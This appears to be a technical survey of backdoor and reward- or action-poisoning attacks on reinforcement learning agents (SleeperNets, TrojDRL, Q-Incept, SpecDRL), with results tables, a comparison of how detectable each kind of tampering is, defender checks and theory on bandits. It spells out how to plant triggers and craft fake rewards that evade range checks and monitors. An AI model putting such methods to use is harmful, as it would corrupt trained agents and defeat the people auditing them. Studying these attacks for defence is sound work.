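An observed return is a noisy estimate of a state's value. A state with a value of 9 might be followed by a return of 3 in one episode and 15 in another, so an individual fake reward can be far from its theoretical value, but the errors average out over many episodes. Clean states also have the same value in both environments, so returns from untampered play are valid estimates for the tampered environment too.

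Step 5 has two settings that the basic rule lacks. The constant $c$ sets the gap between the target action and the others, which is $2c$ instead of 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the future return the attacker subtracts, up to all of it at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$ the reward at the poisoned step is $\pm c$, the same static rule as in TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues added $\alpha$ because large changes to rewards may make it harder for a neural network to generalise.

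The published pseudocode for step 6 seems to differ from the theory. It subtracts the discounted fake reward from the previous reward and adds the whole observed return, $\gamma \hat V(s_t)$. That return includes later rewards that also remain in the record, so a literal implementation would count them twice. Suppose every natural reward near the poisoned step is 1, the return from step $t+1$ is 9, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The clean return from step $t-1$ is 9.19, but after the edit it would be 16.48. Replacing $\hat V(s_t)$ with the original reward at step $t$ would avoid this. The error would affect few steps at a low poisoning rate, and the code used for the experiments may not contain it.

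### Results in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on agents trained with PPO. They used Breakout, Q\*bert, Car Racing (a top-down racing game), Highway Merge (a driving task where the agent should move left to make room for a vehicle entering the highway), Safety Car (a simulated robot car that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles), and Trade BTC (bitcoin trading based on daily prices from 2020 to 2024).

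In the four environments with image observations, the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard at the top of each frame. For Safety Car, the attacker set four distance-sensor readings as if there were a vase on each side of the car, which could never occur naturally because the real environment contains only one vase. For Trade BTC, the researchers added an input that was 1 when the trigger was present and 0 otherwise. They did not alter the price data because a changed price might make the target action a sensible trade.

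The target actions could do serious damage at the wrong moment. They included turning right in Car Racing, merging right in Highway Merge and betting everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin. The maximum poisoning rate was 0.03% for the two Atari games, 0.005% for Trade BTC and 0.5% for the other three.

The SleeperNets paper compares its attack with TrojDRL-W, the version of TrojDRL that does not alter actions, and BadRL-M, which uses a hand-made trigger. Each attack was run three times at each of two values of $c$, and the paper reports the better result for each. It measures benign return during training because the victim would be watching that curve.

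| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Trade BTC | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |

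*Attack success rate / benign return as a share of a clean agent's, capped at 100%.*

SleeperNets reached 100% success in all six environments, and its benign return averaged at least 96.5% of a clean agent's in each. Its advantage over TrojDRL-W depended heavily on the task.

In Trade BTC, the static attack was nearly as good, with 97.5% success and no loss of benign return. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the task is easy to attack because the agent can undo a bad trade the next day, so it risks only one day's price movement. That fits the first counterexample, since the fake reward has little to outweigh if the target action has little effect on later rewards. In this task, a $c$ of 0.1 was enough.

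In Car Racing, a wrong turn can make the car spin out. At $c = 5$, an agent poisoned with TrojDRL-W earned 96% of a clean agent's return, but took the target action only 18% of the time when it saw the trigger. At $c = 10$, the success rate rose to 73%, but the benign return fell to 27%. The two counterexamples predict this dilemma, although the experiment doesn't show that the second one explains why the agent's driving got worse.

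On Car Racing, results also varied widely between runs for TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M. TrojDRL-W averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what two runs near 100% and one near 19% would produce. BadRL-M averaged 44% with a similar spread, which would fit one success and two failures. With three runs each, the exact averages mean little, but SleeperNets at its best setting succeeded every time.

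BadRL-M did worst in Highway Merge, where it almost never succeeded. Rathbun and colleagues explain that the high-damage states it looks for are rare in this task, so the attack poisoned far fewer steps than its budget allowed.

In the experiments, all three attacks also stopped poisoning whenever their current success rate was 100%. This helped SleeperNets most because it often reached 100% early in training. Its actual poisoning rate fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Trade BTC. To do the same, an attacker has to keep testing the agent while it trains, which takes more access than editing episodes alone.

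### Is it the dynamic reward or the later editing?

SleeperNets differs from TrojDRL-W both in its reward rule and in when the attacker edits the data, so the main comparison can't tell which matters. Runs with different values of $\alpha$ help, because $\alpha = 0$ turns off the part of the reward that depends on future return. In the version published at NeurIPS, Rathbun and colleagues report these success rates:

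| Environment | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing, $c = 5$ | 23.2% | 29.1% | 97.1% |
| Car Racing, $c = 10$ | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Highway Merge, $c = 5$ | 28.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Highway Merge, $c = 10$ | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert, $c = 1$ | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

*SleeperNets' attack success rate as the attacker subtracts more of the estimated future return.*

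In Car Racing, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the value term. Without it, the agent took the target action about 22% of the time, which may not be much more often than it would have turned right anyway. With the full term, the attack succeeded 97% of the time at the lower $c$ and 100% at the higher one, and the agent still drove about as well as one trained without poisoning.

Editing after the episode did not help there by itself. At $c = 10$, SleeperNets without the value term had a much lower success rate than TrojDRL-W's 73%. But the TrojDRL-W agent drove very poorly, and an agent that drives badly has less future reward to lose by turning right, which may have made the static reward easier to learn from.

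The value term mattered much less in other environments. With $\alpha = 0$, SleeperNets still reached at least 99.9% success in Breakout, Safety Car and Trade BTC at both values of $c$, and 100% in Q\*bert at the higher value. The Safety Car figures in the main results match a run with $\alpha = 0$. Although Rathbun and colleagues present SleeperNets as a dynamic attack, some of its success came from runs that used static rewards at the poisoned steps.

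The clearest evidence for the other cause comes from Highway Merge, where Rathbun and colleagues compared all three attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They set $\alpha = 0$ for SleeperNets, so each attack used the same $\pm c$ at poisoned steps.

| $c$ | SleeperNets, $\alpha = 0$ | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
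| 40 | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 56.7% | 0.1% |

*Attack success rate in Highway Merge.*

SleeperNets did far better than TrojDRL-W at every value of $c$, and its benign return stayed at about 98% or above while TrojDRL-W's fell to around 90% at the higher values. Rathbun and colleagues credit the outer-loop approach. TrojDRL-W may do worse because its agent learns to avoid merging right when it sees the patch, which leaves the attacker few examples to reward. SleeperNets avoids this problem because its agent acts on the clean picture.

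The comparison still doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing. Even at $\alpha = 0$, the published algorithm corrects the reward at the previous step, which TrojDRL-W doesn't do. That correction is meant to protect normal play rather than to teach the target action, so it seems less likely to explain the gap in success rates. Applying TrojDRL's exact reward rule after the episode, without the correction, would isolate the effect of timing.

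Results were similar when the poisoning rate varied. With $c = 40$ and $\alpha = 0$, SleeperNets reached 95% success when the attacker poisoned 0.25% of steps and 100% at 0.5%. TrojDRL-W needed a rate of 2.5% to reach 92%, and its benign return fell by 11% at that rate. (The table of these results appears to swap the labels of TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M, judging from the text and the other experiments.) But SleeperNets had only 1% success at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and its benign return dropped to 77% at a rate of 5%.

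### SpecDRL and the size of the distortion

The main weakness Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge is that the fake rewards can grow without limit. If an agent earns 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which the episode never ends has a value of 100. With $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the reward for taking the target action just before such a state would be 1 − 99 = −98, although every natural reward is 1. A victim scanning for outliers could easily find it. Lowering $\alpha$ shrinks these rewards, but in Car Racing it also made the attack fail.

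*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) introduces SpecDRL, a later attack that tries to limit the distortion. Like SleeperNets, it is dynamic and edits finished episodes. Its reward rule keeps the value function consistent to within a small tolerance $\epsilon$, so each state's value should still roughly equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The rule also limits how much the poisoning can change the overall return.

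Keeping returns within a bound does not necessarily keep individual rewards within it. In SleeperNets, the low reward at the trigger and the high reward just before it are meant to cancel out in the return from the earlier step, but either reward could be far outside the normal range. A victim who checks each reward separately might therefore notice an attack that barely changes any return.

SpecDRL also selects influential steps to poison, rather than picking steps at random as SleeperNets does. It bases the selection on the reward still to come in the episode and the error in the agent's value prediction at that step. It changes the trigger too, placing it in the parts of the observation space to which the agent is least sensitive so that it is harder to see.

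In tests on 12 Atari games, SpecDRL had a success rate close to 100%, and agents learned the backdoor faster and kept their benign performance. This is a broader test than the two Atari games in SleeperNets, but static attacks already did well on some Atari games. Car Racing and Highway Merge would be a harder test of the new reward rule, because Rathbun and colleagues found the largest gaps between attacks there.

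## Are altered actions easier to detect than altered rewards?

In SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues leave the agent's actions alone because, they write, attacks that change actions are easier to detect than attacks on observations and rewards, lead to more conservative policies, and require a more powerful attacker. In an appendix, they repeat the point about detection, this time as a belief, to justify comparing SleeperNets with the version of TrojDRL that doesn't force actions. Neither passage cites evidence, and the experiments don't include a detector.

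The claim concerns forced actions, which are the kind TrojDRL and BadRL use. Rewritten actions leave different traces, because the environment never executes them.

### Why forced actions might give an attack away

Rathbun and colleagues don't explain why forced actions should be easier to spot, but one likely reason is that the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. If the policy picks left and the environment executes no-op, anyone who logs both will see the difference. A clean training run should contain no such mismatches, so even one is suspicious.

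Forced actions also change what happens in the environment. If the attacker forces the car in Highway Merge to move right, it may hit another vehicle and end the episode early, whereas editing a reward cannot cause a crash at that step.

However, a reward-only attack can also cause crashes once it starts to work. In the weaker version of TrojDRL, the agent sees the trigger during training, and an agent that has learned the backdoor responds by taking the target action. The car then moves right as if the attacker had forced it to. SleeperNets and Q-Incept avoid these accidents because their attackers add the trigger after the episode, even though Q-Incept changes actions. Accidents during training therefore depend on both when the attacker intervenes and whether the attacker changes actions.

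The point about conservative policies is also unexplained. An agent whose controls sometimes fail may learn to keep away from danger, much as a driver with unreliable steering would leave more room. At a poisoning rate of 0.03%, this effect should be small. The closest evidence is BadRL's test on Breakout with 0.3% of steps poisoned, where forcing actions damaged normal play more than leaving them alone did. This shows that the agent played worse, but not necessarily more cautiously.

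Whether changing actions takes a more powerful attacker than changing rewards depends on the attacker's access. Someone who only supplies a simulator can't change the action that the client's policy picked. But the SleeperNets attacker has broken into the training machine and edits stored episodes there. An attacker who can overwrite a stored reward can usually overwrite the action stored next to it. In their 2025 paper on Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues adopt the SleeperNets attacker and let it edit actions as well.

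### Altered rewards can also stand out

A reward-only attack is not necessarily safer for the attacker, since Rathbun and colleagues concede that a victim might spot the large rewards in SleeperNets as outliers. The range check from their Q-Incept paper flags any reward outside the reward bounds, and it never raises a false alarm if the defender has the right bounds. A single reward outside the bounds reveals the tampering, and the attacker behind the rewards of −5 to +6 on Q\*bert could poison up to 45,000 steps (0.3% of 15 million).

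Q\*bert's normal range of 0 to 1 comes from the common practice of clipping Atari rewards. A reward of +6 can reach the agent only if the attacker changes it after the clipping. If the victim clips rewards later, just before the agent learns from them, the fake rewards shrink to fit the range, which removes the evidence but also weakens the attack.

A range check misses any fake reward that the environment could have given. In Pong, where the player gains 1 for winning a point and loses 1 for conceding one, TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1 would pass. In a trading task, the defender may not know the bounds, because rewards depend on market prices. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks on fixed datasets, calls for defences that go beyond simple outlier detection.

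Q-Incept is designed to pass the range check, but it relies on rewriting actions to do so. Rathbun and colleagues found that it changed the action in about half of the steps it poisoned, and in about 87% by the end of training on CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence task. They describe its rewards as indistinguishable from natural ones and conclude that the attack is extremely hard to detect, but they did not test whether a defender could find the rewritten actions. Training the attack's extra network also slows the simulation, which the researchers say may be detectable. On Q\*bert, Q-Incept ran at 730 simulation steps per second, compared with 1,038 for SleeperNets and 987 for TrojDRL.

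The 2024 paper therefore favours an attack that does not alter the actions, and the 2025 paper favours one that keeps the rewards within their normal range. Neither paper compares how easily a defender could detect each kind of tampering.

### What a defender could check

The table below lists six possible checks. The range check comes from the Q-Incept paper, and SleeperNets assumes that the victim watches the agent's returns. The other four checks, and most of the table's entries, are inferences from how training code stores its data rather than experimental results.

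| Check | Inserted trigger | Altered reward | Forced action | Rewritten action | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward range | Misses | Catches if out of bounds | Misses | Misses | The environment's reward bounds |
| Recomputed rewards | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches only if the reward depends on the action | A trusted reward function and the true state |
| Chosen against executed action | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses, unless the defender also checks the stored action | Logs that the attacker can't edit |
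| Replay in a clean simulator | Catches | Catches | Misses | Usually catches | A clean, repeatable simulator and its random seeds |
| Recomputed PPO probabilities | Catches if added after the episode | Misses | Depends on which probability the code saved | Catches, unless the attacker corrects the probability | A copy of the policy that collected each batch |
| Monitoring of returns | Misses | Catches only if play suffers | Catches only if play suffers | Catches only if play suffers | A clean run for comparison |

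*What each check would reveal about each kind of tampering, taken separately.*

Recomputing rewards can catch fake rewards that a range check would miss, such as a reward of 1 at a step where the real reward was 0. To do this, the defender needs the information that determines the reward, such as the game's internal score, which the on-screen image may not fully show. If the attacker wrote the reward function, recomputing rewards with it won't reveal the tampering.

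To compare the action the agent chose with the one the environment executed, a defender needs a log on each side of the connection between the policy and the environment. This check finds forced actions but misses actions rewritten in the stored record, because the environment executed what the agent chose. To find those, the defender must also compare the agent's choice with the stored action. A malicious simulator can defeat the first check by accepting the agent's action and secretly executing a different one, as in Daze.

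To replay a game, the defender restarts a clean simulator with the same random seeds and feeds it the recorded actions. If the attacker replaced "left" with "no-op" before execution and the no-op was recorded, the replay matches the original game and doesn't reveal the change. If the attacker instead changed "left" to "no-op" in the record after execution, the paddle stays still in the replay although it moved in the original, so the two games diverge.

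A replay in a clean simulator would still expose an attack that forces actions, because such an attack also inserts a trigger and usually changes the reward. The replay would show the image without the trigger patch, and the real reward. Replay is the most thorough check in the table, but it is impossible for a robot that trained in the physical world, and it doesn't help a client whose only simulator came from the attacker.

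### PPO's saved probabilities

A rewritten action can leave a mismatch in PPO's saved probabilities, which the defender can test for. Until the first update on a new batch, the policy is unchanged, so recomputing a probability from the stored picture and action should give the saved number, apart from rounding. If the policy gave "left" a probability of 0.7 and "no-op" 0.1, and the attacker changes "left" to "no-op", the ratio of the recomputed probability to the saved one is about 0.14 instead of 1.

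Inserting a trigger after the episode also affects this check, even if the attacker changes no actions, because the saved probability came from the clean picture and the recomputed one comes from the picture with the patch. Early in training, the patch might only change the probability of left from 0.70 to 0.69. Once the agent has learned the backdoor, the patch makes it put nearly all its probability on the target action, so the probability of left might fall from 0.70 to 0.001.

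If this inference is right, SleeperNets becomes easier to detect as it succeeds, even though it is a reward-only attack. The weaker version of TrojDRL would pass the check because its agent saw the patch before acting, so the saved probability already reflects it. An attacker with access to the policy network could avoid detection by recomputing the probability and overwriting the saved one. The check doesn't apply to DQN, which stores no action probabilities.

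### Who is in a position to look

Many of these checks are useless to a client who can't trust the logs. TrojDRL's strong attacker can give the client any log. Kiourti and colleagues also describe a client who watches the training, but that client faces only the weak attacker, who doesn't alter actions. Comparing chosen and executed actions therefore helps neither client. It could help against an intruder who has broken into the connection between the policy and the environment but can't edit the defender's logs.

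Many defences that look for triggers don't need the training log. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier methods by whether they need the policy's parameters or clean data, and presents a method that needs neither. It uses a simulator to search for inputs that make the agent perform badly, and it detected backdoors more than 99% of the time in a contest between simulated humanoids. How the attacker altered the training data affects such a method only through the finished policy. The search might miss a backdoor whose target action does little harm, because it looks for low returns.

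Other detectors do examine training data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers De-Pois, which flags suspicious data points using a second model trained on clean samples. In principle, such a detector could detect an unusual combination of picture, action and reward even if each looks normal on its own. But it needs clean samples, which a client who relies on the attacker's simulator may not have.

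### A worked example

Suppose an agent trains for 1,000,000 steps and the attacker poisons 300 of them, or 0.03%. The attacker forces the target action at 150 of the poisoned steps and other actions at the remaining 150, as in the strong version of TrojDRL. Without interference, the policy would take the target action 25% of the time.

The 300 poisoned steps would normally contain about 75 target actions, but now contain 150. Can a defender find the extra 75 by counting actions in the full log? The expected count is 250,000, and if the steps are independent its standard deviation is

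$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 433.$$

The excess is 75 actions and the standard deviation is 433, so the excess is about 0.17 standard deviations. If the attacker left the other 150 poisoned steps to the policy, the excess would be 112.5 actions, or 0.26 standard deviations, and neither would stand out. The defender would also need to know the normal rate of 25% precisely, which is unrealistic because how often an agent takes each action changes as it learns. Even if the defender knew the rate, the attacker would have to poison about 5,200 steps in the original pattern before the excess reached three standard deviations.

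Altered actions are much easier to detect if the defender has a log of both the chosen and executed actions. If the policy picks evenly among four actions, about 225 of the 300 forced actions will differ from its choice, and one mismatch is enough to reveal the tampering. Checking a random 1% of the steps would find at least one mismatch about 89% of the time.

How easily altered rewards are detected also depends on what the defender checks. The attacker's 150 rewards of +1 and 150 rewards of −1 add up to zero, so they are hard to see in the agent's total reward. In Breakout, however, a range check flags every −1. A defender who can recompute rewards would find nearly all 300 fake ones, since most steps in Breakout bring no reward. Recomputing the rewards in a random 1% of the log would reveal the attack about 95% of the time.

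In this example, the claim in SleeperNets is true for a defender who can compare chosen and executed actions but can't check the rewards. It is false for a defender who has only an ordinary training log and the game's reward bounds, because the false rewards are obvious and the forced actions are nearly invisible. A defender who can verify both actions and rewards would easily find either kind of tampering.

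### Measuring how quickly altered actions show

Some researchers have defined detectability mathematically, although for attacks other than backdoors. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) studied an attacker who tries to reduce a deployed agent's reward by changing its actions before they reach the system it controls. The agent has finished learning, so its policy is fixed. The victim knows which action the policy chose and sees the resulting state, but can't see which action the system executed.

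The victim therefore has to notice that the system is responding strangely. Let $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the normal probabilities of the next state after action $a$, and $P^\phi(\cdot \mid s,a)$ the probabilities under attack. Russo and Proutiere measure detectability by the information rate,

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\phi(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. Here the divergence $I$ is the average evidence for the attack in each new observation. If the victim accepts one false alarm every $\bar T$ steps on average, and $\bar T$ is large, the best possible detector takes roughly $\ln(\bar T)/I$ steps to detect the attack in the worst case. With one false alarm per million steps, that is about 69 steps if $I = 0.2$ and about 690 if $I = 0.02$.

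Earlier work often tried to make attacks stealthy by limiting how far the altered action could be from the original. Russo and Proutiere argue that this doesn't guarantee stealth, because a small change in an action can have a conspicuous effect on the system. They tested two attacks on an agent that manages inventory under uncertain demand. One limited the distance between the actions, and the other limited the information rate. Both reduced the agent's performance by a similar amount, but the second took about three times as long to detect.

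The attack that was harder to detect chose its actions partly at random, which made its effects hard to distinguish from natural variation in demand. If a system had no randomness and the victim knew exactly how it should respond, a single observation would reveal an altered action that led to a different state. This suggests that forced actions should be easier to detect in a deterministic game than on a noisy robot, provided the defender knows which action the policy chose. TrojDRL's stored record wouldn't be enough, because it contains the forced action and the state that action produced.

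Russo and Proutiere prove an upper limit on the damage that altered actions can do, which depends on how much an altered action can change the next state. If replacing an action hardly affects the next state, the attack is hard to detect but can't do much damage. A backdoor attacker can partly avoid this trade-off during training, because the aim then is to teach the agent a habit that does damage later.

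### Altered observations that look natural

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, applied a similar idea to observations, again during deployment. Their attacker changes what a trained agent sees, but must keep the distribution of observation and action sequences close to normal, with a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$, the victim can't detect the attack however much data it collects.

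In one example, an environment starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. The victim sees the state and chooses an action, and without an attack its expected return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the victim then sees A two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack. If the attacker always misreports A but misreports B only half the time, the victim still sees B two thirds of the time. This attack does slightly less damage, leaving a return of 1/6, but it is undetectable.

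The study also tested attacks on four simulated control tasks, using a detector trained on normal runs and set to raise false alarms 3% of the time. The detector caught earlier kinds of attack nearly 100% of the time but rarely caught the new ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks showed the same pattern, though that is too few to rule out a modest ability to recognise the new attacks.

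By this standard, the trigger itself is a weakness in most backdoor attacks. The proofs in SleeperNets assume that triggered states never occur naturally. A defender who knew every image the clean environment could produce could therefore detect the attack from one triggered image, whatever the attacker did to actions or rewards. Real defenders rarely know this much, and they may mistake a small patch in the corner of a game screen for a harmless glitch.

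### Testing whether rewards are consistent

The most direct evidence about altered rewards during training comes from bandits, which are simpler learning problems with no changing states. The learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm gives random rewards from a fixed distribution. Earlier attacks, including the one in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018), manipulate the rewards so that the learner keeps choosing the attacker's target arm.

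Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that lowering an arm's rewards partway through makes them inconsistent over time. Their detector calculates the arm's average reward after each pull and puts a margin of error around it. After $n$ pulls, the margin is

$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}},$$

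where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, $N$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole run. If the ranges from different times have no value in common, the detector reports an attack.

With the values from one of their simulations ($\sigma = 0.1$, $N = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$), the margin is 0.36 after one pull and 0.056 after 100. If an arm's first reward is 1, its true average should lie between 0.64 and 1.36. If its observed average after 100 pulls is 0.5, the new range is about 0.44 to 0.56. These ranges don't overlap, so the detector raises an alarm.

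The test detected the attack by Jun and colleagues with high probability in simulations. Wang and colleagues also proved that, against two standard bandit algorithms, whether an attack can succeed undetected depends on the first reward from the first arm the learner pulls. If that reward exceeds the target arm's true average by more than $\beta(1)$, an undetected attack will almost certainly fail. If the difference is smaller, the attacker can succeed with high probability without being detected.

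The stealthy attack lowers most other arms' rewards by a constant amount from the first pull. The test can only detect a change in how rewards behave, so it doesn't flag rewards that are false from the start but consistent.

A similar test might find SleeperNets more easily than TrojDRL, because SleeperNets' dynamic rewards for the same picture and action drift during training, while TrojDRL's static rewards stay the same. SleeperNets also alters rewards just before the trigger, where the pictures look normal and the defender may have genuine rewards to compare them with. This is an inference from the reward rules, and it would be hard to test on image-based games because the agent rarely sees exactly the same picture twice.

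## What has been proved about reward attacks and action attacks on simple learners

An attacker targeting a bandit learner only has to make one arm look best, because the learner's choices never change its state. The next simplest case is a tabular environment, which has few enough states and actions that the learner can store a separate value for each state-action pair. Researchers have proved more about attacks on these two kinds of learner than about attacks on deep networks. Their results include conditions under which an attacker has to change actions as well as rewards.

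### A different goal from a backdoor

In these attacks, the attacker picks a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, which specifies an action for every state, and wants the agent to always follow it. The attacker uses no trigger, so it doesn't alter observations. The attacker also doesn't need to preserve the agent's benign return, because the aim is to make the agent abandon its original task.

Papers on these attacks mostly judge them by their cost. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The attacker sits between the learner and the environment and pays for every change:

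$$\text{cost} = \sum |\text{reported reward} - \text{real reward}| + \text{number of changed actions}.$$

If the attacker's total interference grows in proportion to $T$, the attacker must keep interfering at the same average rate. A backdoor attacker who poisons a fixed 0.03% of steps does this, though at a low rate. If the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$, it is about 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

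An attack with a low cost can still be easy to detect. Changing one action adds 1 to the attack's cost, even if the victim can immediately see the change in its logs.

These attackers replace the action the learner chose, but unlike in TrojDRL, the record still shows the learner's choice, so the learner attributes the result to that choice. They mainly aim to make every action except the target look bad, rather than to supply examples of the target action.

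### What Rangi and colleagues proved

The results of Rangi and colleagues depend on whether the reported rewards must stay within a fixed range:

| Reported rewards | What the attacker changes | Can the attacker always succeed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Rewards only | No | – |
| Between 0 and 1 | Actions only | No | – |
| Between 0 and 1 | Both | Yes | Order $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Unbounded | Rewards only | Yes | Order $\sqrt{T}$ |

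*Costs leave out logarithmic factors.*

The two positive results apply to any learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Regret is the total reward the learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. Neither attack requires the attacker to know the environment in advance. Rangi and colleagues also argue that, in general, a combined attack must make changes totaling at least order $\sqrt{T}$, because a robust learner can withstand smaller attacks.

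The two negative results each mean that the attacker fails for at least one combination of environment and target policy. Both assume that the attacker may interfere only when the agent departs from the target policy, a condition the paper's abstract omits. Rangi and colleagues impose it because an agent that has learned the target policy follows it nearly all the time, so interfering on those steps would make the total interference proportional to $T$.

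### A two-action example

The proof uses an environment with two states, which can be pictured as rooms A and B. Each episode lasts two steps, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or switch rooms.

| Room | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent always to stay. From room A, that policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

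Suppose the attacker can change only rewards. The lowest reward it can report for switching is 0. But an agent that switches to B and then stays there earns 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, which is still more than 0.5. The attacker can't change the 0.6, because staying in B follows the target policy.

An attacker that can change only actions can at best make switching earn the same as staying, which gives the learner no reason to prefer staying. If the attacker lets the agent switch, the agent earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If it secretly makes the agent stay, the agent earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as under the target policy. Unbounded rewards would not help this attacker, because it can only pass on rewards that the environment really gives.

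If the attacker can change both actions and rewards, it makes the agent stay whenever the agent chooses "switch" in A, and reports a reward of 0. Switching now seems to earn 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so staying is better. The forced action keeps the agent out of B, where the larger reward was, and without the false reward the two choices would seem equally good. The same rule works in every tabular environment where the target actions have positive average rewards. Every choice leads to the same next state as the target action would, so the agent can't gain anything later by choosing a different action now.

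The learner's regret limits how often the attacker has to interfere. Each departure from the target policy seems to add at least 0.25 to the regret, so a learner with a total regret of 1,000 can depart at most 4,000 times. If regret is about $\sqrt{T}$, the attacker interferes in at most 2% of steps over 10,000 episodes and 0.2% over a million. The attacker therefore needs to interfere less often when the learner finds the best policy faster.

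### How far the negative result reaches

Without the condition on when the attacker may interfere, a reward-only attack always succeeds. The attacker can report a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for everything else, so no policy can earn more than the target policy. This rule is static and keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Its only drawback is that the attacker has to keep inflating rewards forever.

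How much the attacker must alter the rewards also depends on the starting room. The attacker could make staying the best choice in both rooms by reporting 0.2 instead of 0.6 for staying in B, and 0 for switching. If every episode begins in A, the agent reaches B only by switching rooms against the attacker's aim, so the attacker rarely has to lower the reward for staying in B. If half the episodes begin in B, the attacker has to lower that reward by 0.4 at both steps of those episodes, or by about $0.4T$ in total.

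A backdoor attacker has less freedom. It can set the reward at a triggered step, but the episode then usually continues through ordinary states, and the attacker should leave their rewards unchanged so that the agent still learns its task. Rathbun and colleagues use a related counterexample to motivate rewriting actions in Q-Incept.

### Why unbounded rewards remove the need to change actions

If rewards can go below 0, the attacker can report −0.2 for switching from A, without changing any actions. Switching and then staying in B earns −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5.

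For an attacker who knows the environment, the general rule for a non-target action is

$$r = Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) - \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \epsilon,$$

where both values assume that the agent follows the target policy afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the target action should win. In the example, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.2. The rule subtracts the value of the next state, as SleeperNets does, but its rewards stay fixed during training because they assume the target policy rather than the agent's current one.

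An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate average rewards during training and otherwise assume the worst case, in which the target action leads to the lowest possible rewards and the other action to the highest. Once the estimates are accurate, this gives a false reward of 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.6 in the example, which is further from the true reward than necessary. The attack cost rises by only a logarithmic factor, because the attacker never has to learn how actions lead from one state to another. In an earlier attack, from *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker does learn this, and Rangi and colleagues calculate that the attack cost grows in proportion to $T$. The comparison is loose, however, because that attack was designed for a whole series of learners.

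### When changing actions alone is enough

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) shows that an attacker who changes only actions can succeed, provided that in every state and at every step some action is worse than the target action. The attacker can then execute the worse action whenever the agent doesn't choose the target, so that the agent gets less reward. Rangi and colleagues' example violates this condition because staying is the worst choice in both rooms. If the agent also had a "wait" action that kept it in the room for a reward of 0.1, the attacker could execute "wait" whenever the agent chose to switch. In A, the agent would then get 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 instead of 0.5.

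Liu and Lai count the cost as the number of changed actions. If the attacker knows the environment, the expected cost is at most

$$\frac{\text{regret}}{\Delta_{\min}},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the target action and the worst action in any state.

A simple action attack swaps the target action with the best one. This makes the target policy look optimal in any environment, but the attacker has to interfere whenever the agent chooses the target action, so the amount of interference is proportional to training time. The attack also does no harm, because an agent that always chose "stay" would really be switching rooms and collecting the highest rewards.

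An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to learn which action is worst. Liu and Lai's attack, LCB-H, only needs to observe the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment. When the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker usually replaces it with the target action. With probability $1/H$, the attacker instead tries the action that might be worst, based on a lower confidence bound on each action's value. Because the attacker does this rarely, there are enough long runs of target actions to estimate what the target policy earns.

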